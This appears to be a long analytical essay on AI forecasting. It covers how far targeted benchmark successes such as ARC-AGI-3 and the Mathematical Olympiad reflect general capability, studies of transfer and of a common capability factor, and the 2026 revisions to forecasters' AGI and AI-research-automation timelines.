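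Chollet has proposed a sensible test for whether a harness is targeted. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out any harness made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that a company offered to all its customers and had not developed for the benchmark. By this test, neither of Astra's harnesses is targeted, because OpenAI already used retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool.

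The adapter also seems to allow a fairer comparison with people, because human players can remember what they were thinking a moment ago without any special aid. But ARC Prize says that a future AGI should also be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and Astra's 62.7% shows that it still relied on help with its memory.

Apart from the harness, OpenAI could also have trained Astra on similar games. ARC Prize considers such training a form of overfitting and tries to discount it, but outsiders cannot reliably detect it. The hidden games differ enough from the public ones that training on the public set alone would probably not explain a nearly perfect score. Training on thousands of varied invented games might explain more of it, although a model that then learns new games well has learned something fairly general.

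With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it won, but found that the best models played about as efficiently as a person once they understood a game. Astra also invented a compact notation for recording the positions of objects and planning its moves.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, described the benchmark as saturated. ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but did not claim that Astra was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much real work lacks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, called Astra a genuine advance. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he thought the main question was how robust Astra's ability to model unfamiliar situations would prove.

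On the hidden games, Astra, a general model, scored 99.9% three months before Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest with 72.56%, though contestants had to use small models that could run offline. ARC Prize (2026) reports that an earlier Tufa Labs entry had improved mostly because of better base models and the ability to see images, and that hand-made tools had made it worse.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

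The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems worth seven points each. In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems had together solved four of that year's problems, for a silver-medal score of 28 points, one short of gold.

AlphaGeometry 2 and AlphaProof were both highly targeted. AlphaGeometry 2 handled only geometry. AlphaProof used the same learning method as AlphaZero and trained by trying to prove or disprove millions of statements in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. People had to translate the contest problems into Lean. AlphaProof also practised on variations of each problem while working on it, and some solutions took up to three days.

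A year later, general models from Google and OpenAI won gold with 35 points. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limits. Google's model had some preparation, as the description of its extra training shows, but unlike AlphaProof, it could also write letters and debug software.

The general models were still behind AlphaProof on the sixth problem. AlphaProof solved it in 2024, when only five human contestants did, while both general models failed the sixth problem in 2025. In July 2026, according to the news agency AFP, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their systems had scored full marks at that year's contest. How far this closes the gap depends on how much of the systems' preparation was aimed at olympiad problems.

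Christiano and Yudkowsky had bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave this twice the probability that Christiano did, so a forecaster who had trusted them equally should have moved to favoring Yudkowsky's model of AI progress two to one. That is a modest update, since both had thought the result unlikely.

Christiano had also written that a bronze or silver medal would not prompt the updates he planned to make for gold. By that rule, AlphaProof's silver medal in 2024 should not have changed the estimated chance of transformative AI by 2040. This seems about right for a system that only did mathematics. But the result was strong evidence about whether an AI would win gold. Anyone who still gave gold Christiano's original 8% chance after a system had come within one point of it, with another contest due in a year, would have been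 much too sceptical.

The gold medal supported his planned increase for transformative AI by 2040 more than his planned increase for a very abrupt takeoff. General models won the medals, which makes the first increase easier to justify. But the best AI scores in the three contests were 28, 35 and 42 points, which looks fairly gradual. Those scores come from different kinds of system, and general models alone probably improved more suddenly, but the series is still weaker evidence for an abrupt takeoff than a sudden jump would have been.

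### How long general systems took

The table lists the month or year in which each kind of system first reached roughly the same level on a milestone.

| Milestone | First targeted solution | First general solution | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess at world-champion level | 1997, Deep Blue | None by August 2025 | Over 28 years |
| ARC-AGI-1, 20% | 2020 | 2024 | About 4 years |
| Winograd sentences, 88% | November 2019 | May 2020, GPT-3 | 6 months |
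| Olympiad, four problems | July 2024 | July 2025 | 12 months |
| ARC-AGI-2, 24% | November 2025 | November 2025 | Weeks |
| ARC-AGI-3, 99% | July 2026, public games | September 2026, semi-private games | About 2 months |

Several of these dates are debatable. GPT-3 scored 88.3% on the Winograd sentences without being given any examples to practise on, but OpenAI acknowledged that many of the sentences had probably appeared in the model's training data. The Olympiad is held once a year, so gaps between its results can only be measured in whole years. The two solutions to version 3 used different sets of games.

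Chess shows how long general systems can lag behind targeted ones. In August 2025, Google's Kaggle held a chess tournament for general models, which OpenAI's o3 won. Magnus Carlsen, who commentated on the final, estimated o3's Elo rating at roughly 1,200, the level of a casual player. The best chess programs are rated above 3,500. General models have improved greatly since then, so Carlsen's estimate is a poor guide to how well they play now.

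The gap in chess may also reflect laboratories' priorities more than the ability of general models. Anyone who wants a strong chess engine can download Stockfish for free, so a laboratory has little reason to train a general model to compete with it. A general model that can use a computer can also run Stockfish. Whether that counts as a general system reaching the milestone depends on why the forecaster chose chess.

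### What the gaps support

The clearest pattern is that general systems caught up sooner when the targeted system was built on a language model. Deep Blue and the first ARC program consisted of fast search and hand-written rules, and general systems took years to match them or never did. In the other four rows, the targeted system contained a language model, and a general one caught up within about a year. This makes sense because a team that succeeds by adding practice or memory to a general model has shown that the model lacks only those things, while a team that succeeds with a hand-written search has shown much less about what a general model lacks.

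Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough forecast from so few cases. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With four successes in four cases, the probability that a general system will match the next such solution within about a year is 5/6, or 83%. For targeted solutions without a language model, with no successes in two cases, the probability is 1/4, or 25%.

The 83% estimate is probably too high because the four cases are not independent. Two involve versions of the same benchmark, and the last three happened after developers learned to train models to reason. If the four count as only two independent cases, the probability falls to 75%. It should be lower still for an obscure task that developers have no reason to train on.

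What a harness adds also matters. The Duke harness let the model consult its past, which is useful for almost any long task, so developers had good reason to build something similar for all their users. ARC Prize's demonstration harness scored higher, but it contained the winning moves for 25 games, so its score gave no indication of what the next general model would do.

### How the choice of cases misleads

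ARC and the Olympiad are in the table because they are famous, and they are famous partly because AI systems recently succeeded at them. Laboratories also report scores on both when they launch a model, so they have good reason to prepare for them. A table of protein-structure prediction, weather forecasting and warehouse robotics, which still rely mostly on specialised systems, would have many more rows where no general system has reached the milestone yet.

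The five closed gaps in the table average a little over a year, but that average excludes open gaps such as the one for chess, which was still growing at the last count. If a targeted system reached a milestone only last month, the gap is either short or still open, so counting only closed gaps makes general systems seem to catch up faster than they do.

The table also leaves out tasks that general models performed first. Before ChatGPT, no company had built a specialised program that could discuss any rich topic at length, though many had tried with voice assistants. Cases like this count against the idea that targeted solutions come before general ones.

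Forecasters would learn more from a list of milestones written before the outcomes were known. Etzioni's 2020 list of "canaries", or early warning signs, is a small example. General models reached his conversation milestone without a targeted system reaching it first. Waymo's specialised system was the first to reach the driving milestone, and no general model is known to have reached it since.

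## Measuring how far targeted training carries over

When a general model catches up with a targeted one, outsiders usually can't tell whether it became more capable overall or trained on the same task. But researchers can experiment on models that anyone can download, and look for patterns in the published scores of other models. They want to measure *transfer*, the improvement that training on some tasks causes on tasks the model did not train for.

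### Giving every model the same preparation

If only one of two students has taken a test-preparation course, an examiner can compare them more fairly by having the other take it too. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) did this with language models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a test during training, such as adding practice questions in the same format. They don't consider it cheating, because the model need not have seen any of the real questions.

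They compared 56 base models, meaning models without the later training that makes a chatbot. Some dated from before November 2023, roughly when developers began to describe adding such material, and some from after it. The researchers tested the models on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, and GSM8K, which has multi-step math problems. They then fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, or on about 600,000 mathematical examples, and tested them again.

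| Percentage points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models' lead, for equal computing power in training | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same lead after equal preparation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models' gain from preparation alone | 8.6 | 22.3 |

About 7% of the newer models' lead remained on MMLU and 3% on GSM8K, and neither remainder was statistically significant. The last row comes from a check in which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues prepared copies of the older models and compared them with the originals. The prepared copies outperformed the originals by a margin similar to the lead that newer models had held.

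Newer models' lead on MMLU seems to have come mostly from the multiple-choice format. When the researchers checked which answer each model gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question, instead of asking it to pick a letter, newer models were no better than older ones. On two other tests, newer models had no lead until the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice.

The mathematical result is harder to interpret, because 600,000 examples teach much more than a format. An older model that catches up after training on them may really have learned the mathematics. So the experiment shows that preparation could account for the newer models' lead, but not that the lead was superficial.

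This result fits both views. Scores rose a long way without a better underlying model, as forecasters would expect under the limited-evidence view. But the extra training produced what had looked like a generation of progress while using very little computing power compared with the original training, as the accumulation view requires.

The method's main weakness is that outsiders can't apply it to the models forecasters care about most. The largest model in the study had 70 billion parameters, and an evaluator without a laboratory's private data for targeted training can't train competitors' models on it.

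More recently, in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) used almost no practice material. They first trained a model by reinforcement learning on a single question with a known answer. The model then practised on the test questions without seeing the answers, and was rewarded whenever it agreed with the majority of its own attempts. To check that this was not just memorisation, they trained the model on half of a test and scored it on the other half, where it did about as well.

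They applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math, a base model, and to versions of it that other teams had trained to reason. Those teams had reported that the reasoning versions scored about 27 points higher on average. Once all the models had received the same preparation, the gap almost vanished. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on a stronger model's solutions and kept its lead.

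A model can't learn a missing fact by polling its own answers, so the base model must already have had most of the ability that the reasoning training seemed to add. This makes the result cleaner than the GSM8K one. But the models had only 1.5 billion or 7 billion parameters, and the base model already specialized in mathematics. The result therefore doesn't show that far longer reinforcement learning on a leading model would also only bring out existing ability.

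### Training on one subject and testing others

A more direct way to measure transfer is to train a model on one subject and test it on others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first tested more than 20 models that other developers had trained to reason. Many had improved in mathematics but little elsewhere. Gains usually transferred better in models trained by reinforcement learning than in those trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked solutions.

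Those models differed in many other ways, so the researchers ran a controlled experiment. They took one base model, Qwen3-14B, and one set of mathematical problems. One copy learned to imitate a stronger model's solutions. Another learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. The table gives average scores on three groups of four tests:

| Tests | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
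|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning (science, coding, planning, medicine) | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Tasks with little reasoning (such as following instructions) | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

The two copies improved by similar amounts in mathematics, but the copy trained by imitation became much worse at tasks that need little reasoning. So a forecaster who knows only that a laboratory trained a model for a milestone cannot tell whether the training helped or harmed its other abilities.

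Huan and colleagues summarise such results in a *transferability index*. For each test, they divide the gain by the base model's score, so that a rise from 10% to 20% counts as a gain of 100%. They average these relative gains within each group. Then:

index = average relative gain on the other group ÷ average relative gain in mathematics × 100

An index of 100 means the model improved as much elsewhere, in relative terms, as it did in mathematics. A negative index usually means it got worse elsewhere. The copy trained by reinforcement learning scored 79.6 on other reasoning tasks and 29.3 on tasks that involve little reasoning.

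Each of these figures suggests impressive transfer largely because of a single test. On the planning test, ACPBench, the base model scored 10.7% and the trained copy 65.4%, a relative gain of over 500%. Without that test, the index for other reasoning falls from about 80 to about 15. Without CoQA, a conversational question-answering test on which the base model scored 10%, the other index falls from 29 to about 5.

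The index can also become very large when the gain in mathematics is small. Another copy, which imitated shorter solutions, improved only slightly in mathematics and got worse at coding and medical questions. Its index for other reasoning was still 741.5, nearly all of it from the planning test.

Gains in percentage points are a steadier measure than the index, and they show real transfer, though much less than the index implies. The copy trained by reinforcement learning gained 26 points in mathematics and about 9 on other reasoning, excluding the planning test. It gained 4 points on the tasks with little reasoning, excluding CoQA.

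Even this may overstate how far the training carried over. All the trained copies scored between 65% and 69% on the planning test, whatever their training method, which suggests that the base model had mainly been failing to answer in the expected way. The study by Wang and Heckel gives reason to suspect that some other gains have the same explanation. A model needs to learn how to format answers for a grader only once, so the first round of training may appear to transfer well and later rounds much less. Researchers could check this by giving the base model a little practice on each test before measuring how much the mathematics training added.

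Neither study measures how much training in one area reduces the training needed in another, which is the number that matters most for the accumulation view. The lowest cost estimate for covering most paid work assumed that each practice environment would make four others unnecessary. Testing that assumption would require training one model on mathematics, giving another no extra training, and counting how many legal or clerical tasks it then takes to bring each to the same standard. All twelve tests in the experiment have answers that a program can mark, so they provide little evidence about transfer to work that is hard to check.

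### What a common factor can and cannot show

Researchers who can't control a model's training can still check whether models that do well on one test also do well on others. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman found this pattern in people's scores on different mental tests, and he proposed that one general ability, *g*, explained it.

The same pattern is strong in AI. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. So a model's rank in coding predicts its rank in mathematics almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

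The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this agreement to place models on one scale even if they have taken different tests. Epoch AI explains that each benchmark has an S-shaped curve, which gives the expected score for a model at each point on the scale. The curve for an easy benchmark rises early and flattens out, while the curve for a hard one stays near zero until much further along.

Statisticians measure the strength of a common factor with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that this first component captured about half the variation in the data behind the index, and that every benchmark contributed to it positively. A much weaker second component separated Anthropic's Claude models from OpenAI's. The Claude models were good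 at operating software but worse at vision and advanced mathematics.

Other estimates of the first component's share of variance are higher. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, obtained 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with 40–60% in typical studies of people. On four benchmarks, the share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived. But the 92% is based on eight models and the 64% on four, far too few to tell whether models are becoming more specialised.

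All these figures partly reflect the passage of time. A model from 2019 does worse than one from 2025 on almost any test, so a sample spanning many years will show a strong common factor even if models released in the same month have quite different strengths.

A more basic problem is that the same pattern would appear in two very different worlds, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep world, one underlying ability determines how well models do at everything, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the contingent world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but laboratories improve them all at once because customers want all of them.

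Suppose a laboratory releases three models (the scores are invented):

| Model | Mathematics, law and coding tests | Unplanned task, deep world | Unplanned task, contingent world |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% each | 20% | 20% |
| Second | 50% each | 50% | 22% |
| Third | 80% each | 80% | 25% |

In both worlds, one factor explains all the variation between the models on the three famous tests. A forecaster who sees only those tests should hardly update, because the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Results differ between the two worlds only on a task that nobody had planned for.

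In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores could correlate without any general ability if the tests drew on overlapping sets of smaller abilities. Correlated scores are even harder to interpret for AI because, as Krakauer notes, laboratories optimise their models for known benchmarks, creating a feedback loop absent from studies of human intelligence.

Preparing models equally removes some of this confusion. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned each of 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. Two benchmarks typically ranked a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time before fine-tuning and about 88% of the time after it. After fine-tuning, one component explained 86% of the variation.

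The agreement in rankings after equal preparation is decent evidence that the models differ in something general, since we wouldn't particularly expect it in the purely contingent world. But most of the benchmarks were multiple choice, and the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so the difference may be little more than the advantage of size. Also, the common factor here measures how well a model does *after* training for a task, which in Chollet's terms makes it a property of the learner. A laboratory with a better learner could train it to a higher standard on any of the 24 tasks, but would still have to train it on each one.

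Epoch AI also took Claude's profile in the leftover variation as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Claude has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but outsiders can't tell how much of its mathematical ability Anthropic trained for directly.

### Looking for tasks that nobody targeted

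Epoch AI proposes testing models on unusual tasks that they can't have been trained on, and checking whether the scores follow the common factor. It is hard to tell which tasks are unusual for a model whose training data is secret, because even new questions may be of a kind it was trained on.

Several tests from October and November 2026 partly measure how far targeted training carries over. *FrontierMat* (2026) tests models on problems from materials research. It redrew its set of problems at random 10,000 times, and GPT-6 Astra came first among five general models in 97% of the draws. Two Qwen models that had scored 94.8% and 94.9% on an older, easier materials test were 18.7 points apart on this one, so the new problems showed a difference that the older test had hidden. There were 129 problems that none of the general models could solve.

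A leading model also leads on a new test in a specialised field, which is some evidence for the deep world. But materials research isn't obscure enough to rule out that AI laboratories had trained their models for it.

Laboratories have targeted coding more than any other subject, and the leading models look less alike there. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave seven models about 100 new programming tasks in codebases they were unlikely to have been trained on. The scores of the top two, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, correlated at only 0.42 across tasks. Their scores differed by at least 40 points on 14 tasks, with Claude ahead on eight and Astra on six.

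If a single ability explained all the scores, two equally strong models should mostly struggle with the same tasks. The result therefore favours separate skills, but only weakly, because each score averages just five runs, and luck in those runs would lower the correlation even between two copies of the same model.

*FlowBench* (2026) tests spatial reasoning, including questions about a scene after something in it has moved. On questions about relations, such as which object is closer to another, GPT-6 Astra answered 94.2% correctly and human participants 87.2%. On questions involving a threshold, such as how many objects lie within a given distance, the model answered 85.6% correctly and the participants 71.3%. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. Language models were long weak at spatial reasoning, so laboratories had an obvious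 reason to work on it.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), consists of 544 questions that people should find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Most benchmarks, by contrast, get harder as models improve. The questions come in families of four close variants to measure whether a model gets such things right every time.

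The best five of 18 models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try and solved every question family at least once. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants. Visual perception questions accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with them than with text questions.

These results seem to fit the contingent world, since models that do research mathematics still miscount mugs, and their mistakes cluster in one area. But the way Kelly and colleagues chose the questions limits what a forecaster can infer.

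They tried each candidate question four times on each of five models, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. They also required that the question be simple and relatable, and that a failure look absurd. If all five models answered a certain kind of question correctly 98% of the time, and the answers were independent, about 33% of these questions would still meet the error requirement by chance.

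A forecaster therefore can't use the exam to estimate how often models fail at simple tasks in general. Because the researchers threw out the questions that caused no trouble, models probably fail simple questions of these kinds less often than the exam suggests. The exam also doesn't show that people are more reliable, because nobody selected its questions for having tripped up a person. People would look unreliable too on an exam made of questions that trip them up. On one type of question in *FlowBench*, about depth in a scene where something had moved, people scored only 54%, and every mistake was the answer that had been right before the movement.

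The exam shows that the failures exist and that they mostly come from inconsistency rather than a complete lack of ability, since the top models solved every family at least once. It can also be used, cautiously, to compare kinds of question. Selection alone can't easily explain why errors are concentrated in vision, because the text questions went through the same filter.

The exam is less useful than it looks for telling the two worlds apart. Its questions were new to the models, but its categories came from mistakes that people had shared widely on social media after model launches, which are exactly the mistakes a laboratory would want to fix. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks that still trip up the leading models. Questions from that contest will have the same bias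 towards tasks that models fail.

### Predictions for an unannounced test

In a better test, the organisers would first list task types without looking at what models could do. The tasks should be obscure and have little commercial value, perhaps cataloguing a village museum's tools or refereeing an invented sport from written reports. The organisers would test models released before they announced the list, and compare models of about the same age. They would then publish half of the task types, keep the other half sealed, and give a small team a month and a fixed budget to train a model on the published half.

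| | First attempt | Published half, after a month's training | Sealed half, after the same training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general ability drives most scores | Close to scores on famous tests of similar difficulty | Slightly better | Slightly better |
| Limited-evidence view | Well below them, and hard to predict from targeted successes | Better, at a cost the view does not specify | Hardly changed |
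| Accumulation view | Possibly well below them | Much better, at low cost | Perhaps hardly changed, but as cheap to train for when its turn comes |

The first attempt is the main test of the limited-evidence view. If models known for successes that came from targeted training do almost as well on the museum's tools, then those successes were better evidence of general capability than the view implies. A poor first attempt is compatible with the accumulation view. That view would be doubtful if the small team used up its month and its budget and results on the published half barely improved, or if each further batch of tasks took as much work as the first and thousands of batches remained.

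## What each view implies for timelines

Without results from a test like the one with the museum's tools, forecasters have to guess how long each new batch of skills will take. Their *timelines*, or probability distributions over when AI will reach a stated level, depend heavily on that guess, so two forecasters who agree on everything a solved milestone shows can still move their dates in opposite directions.

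### One update, two directions

This example uses illustrative figures for two possible worlds. In the first, AI can't do most paid work until somebody invents a new learning method, perhaps one that lets a model learn a job as a new employee does. In the second, companies automate most paid work by adding skills in batches, using methods much like today's. The forecaster initially gives the second world a 30% chance, then raises it to 56.25% after seeing a cheap targeted solution, as in the earlier calculation.

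To forecast broad automation within ten years, the forecaster averages the chances in the two worlds, weighted by how likely each world is:

| | Chance if a new method is needed | Chance if skills accumulate | Forecast before | Forecast after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation is fast | 20% | 60% | 32% | 43% |
| Accumulation is slow | 20% | 10% | 17% | 14% |

The forecast moves by about a quarter of the gap between the two worlds' timelines. If the timelines are the same, the forecast doesn't move, however few resources the solution took.

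A success can make a forecaster expect automation later. The forecaster in the second row thinks companies could reach automation by accumulating solutions, but that it would take decades. The cheap solution makes this slow route more likely, and makes it less likely that automation depends on one invention that could come at any time. Similarly, Millidge moved his expected date for AGI slightly later because laboratories seemed to need so much targeted training.

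The same update can also lower the forecast for one date and raise it for another. If accumulation is slow but dependable, it might have a 90% chance of bringing broad automation within 30 years, compared with 60% if a new method is needed. The update then raises the 30-year forecast from 69% to 77%, while still lowering the ten-year forecast from 17% to 14%.

These calculations hold the speed of accumulation fixed, but a quick solution is also evidence about that speed. A forecaster who expected the work to take six months and learns that it took two weeks should raise the 10% as well. Raising it to about 15% is enough to cancel the fall in the ten-year forecast.

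### How fast accumulation might go

The earlier cost estimate is consistent with either row, because today's task writers could make a million practice environments well within a decade, but not 20 million without a lot of help from AI.

The other large uncertainty is work with no clear pass mark. Wiblin (2026) reviewed several attempts to measure how well models do such work in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. Andon Labs had one AI manage a café in Stockholm and another manage a shop in San Francisco. The café's manager hired baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it sometimes forgot to order food, and the bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Within a year, the amount models made in a simulated vending-machine business rose from about $1,000 to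 about $10,000, but the designers thought a good human player could make over $60,000.

Models were clearly improving at such work. Wiblin complained that nobody could tell whether they were improving faster or slower than at tidy tasks, because the two kinds of work have no common scale. That comparison would greatly help forecasters judge which row of the table is closer to the truth.

More recent models still fall short on at least some ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its capabilities index.

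### What a trend already includes

Many forecasters don't reason from separate worlds at all. They extend a trend, and a trend may already contain the cheap targeted solutions.

Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, argued that better RL environments were unlikely to lift AI progress above its trend. Some people expected a jump because laboratories had been using poor environments and would soon have good ones. Greenblatt thought that better environments had already driven a substantial part of the progress since late 2024, so he expected further improvements to help keep progress on trend. A steady trend is the sum of many advances, each of which can look like a turning point to the people working on it. If no promising advances were in sight, he would expect progress to slow.

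A milestone reached on schedule should move a trend-based forecast very little. For example, a forecaster might be 80% confident that the trend will continue, and think a milestone has a 90% chance of being reached this year if it does and a 50% chance if it doesn't. Success would raise their confidence in the trend to 88%, whereas failure would lower it to 44%, because they expected success.

Greenblatt considered the objection that labs had only recently begun to take environments seriously. He replied that labs would divert the extra effort from other work that was probably almost as useful. He also doubted that progress would jump once models could build good environments by themselves. He expected any acceleration to be gradual, because models would first spend a long time helping people build mediocre environments.

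Greenblatt did allow for breakthroughs large enough to break the trend. He counted perhaps two in about 20 years, deep learning at scale and the pretraining of language models, which suggests roughly one a decade. That rate gives a rough check on the 20% in the first world. If one such breakthrough in five supplied the missing learning method, and they arrived at random, the chance of getting it within ten years would be about 18%. The chance would be about 10% with one breakthrough every 20 years and about 25% with one every seven, the other rates he found reasonable. The one in five is a guess, and companies would also need time to put the method to use.

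In the calculation with two worlds, a forecaster who took the 60% from a trend has already counted a steady supply of milestones reached through targeted engineering, and would count them twice by updating on each one. But a steady trend in software is weak evidence about when models will be able to run the café. Greenblatt was mainly discussing software tasks that are easy to check, and he expected models to do better on those than in real use.

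### How Greenblatt changed his forecast

The trend Greenblatt follows comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person.

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought that much more reinforcement learning might bring very fast progress, perhaps an eight-hour time horizon by that summer. By August, progress had sped up somewhat, with the horizon doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and around 210 over the longer run. But there had been no jump, and he lowered his forecasts in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). His probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 fell from 25% to about 15%, and his probability for the start of 2033 fell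 from 50% to 45%.

He reasoned backwards from the first date. He thought models would probably first have to complete month-long software tasks 80% of the time. To do that by the start of 2028, the length of the tasks they could complete that reliably would have to double every 96 days. He expected it to double every 170 days, so he put the chance of meeting that deadline at about 25%. He thought automating research engineering would then probably take substantially more than a year, and automating the rest of AI research perhaps another three to 18 months.

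Greenblatt's timeline lengthened in a year of unusually fast progress because he had given some probability to even faster progress. He also noted that the year's progress made an early plateau less likely. This was a reason to raise the 2033 figure, but he judged that it did not outweigh the reasons to lower it.

### The revisions of 2026

Progress soon outpaced his estimate, and by mid-2026 the horizon had been doubling about every four months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how quickly one careful forecast became outdated. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the horizon would grow from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, although the plausible range ran from 5 to 66.

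The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during that year. The group has published several revisions to its forecast of when an "automated coder" will arrive, which it defines as the point where the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The change came partly from new measurements and partly from his judgement. Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

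*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives Kokotajlo's median in August as November 2027, Halstead's as January 2029 and Lifland's as January 2030. Their medians differed by more than two years even though they worked closely together on the same model.

The largest revisions came in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on the company's internal data and interviews with staff. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a news report on the findings, Anthropic's models had been gaining about 29 points a year on an internal index since October 2025, up from about 15. That is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the tests' difficulty, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the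 current speedup.

If so, AI alone had sped up progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, say even the most aggressive version of their August model had given this less than a 4% chance. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. Greenblatt was also surprised, having expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

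Patel, who had expected AGI to take a decade or two, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz (2026) reports this in *Quickly, There's No Time* and thinks some of the other revisions go too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below.

| Date | Forecaster | What they forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 | 25% | About 15% |
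| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Median date for an automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| July 2026 | Wiblin | Arrival of AGI | – | About a year sooner |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 | Likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | Patel | AGI, then superintelligence | A decade or two | By 2030 |

The November evidence comes largely from work that laboratories can target. Most tests in the index have definite goals and answers that a program can check. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR says much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the speedup, but outsiders can't see why, or how much of the speedup came from better RL environments. If much of it did, Greenblatt's trend argument was less reliable than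 it seemed in 2025.

METR's tests suggest that models' research judgement is lagging. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful.

### Were forecasters too dismissive?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored about 18 months of forecasts in October. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd found that a reader could have done well by assuming that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

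| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters, METR horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters, OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
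| AI researchers, median date for solving a problem like the Millennium Prize ones | About 2054 | September 2026 |

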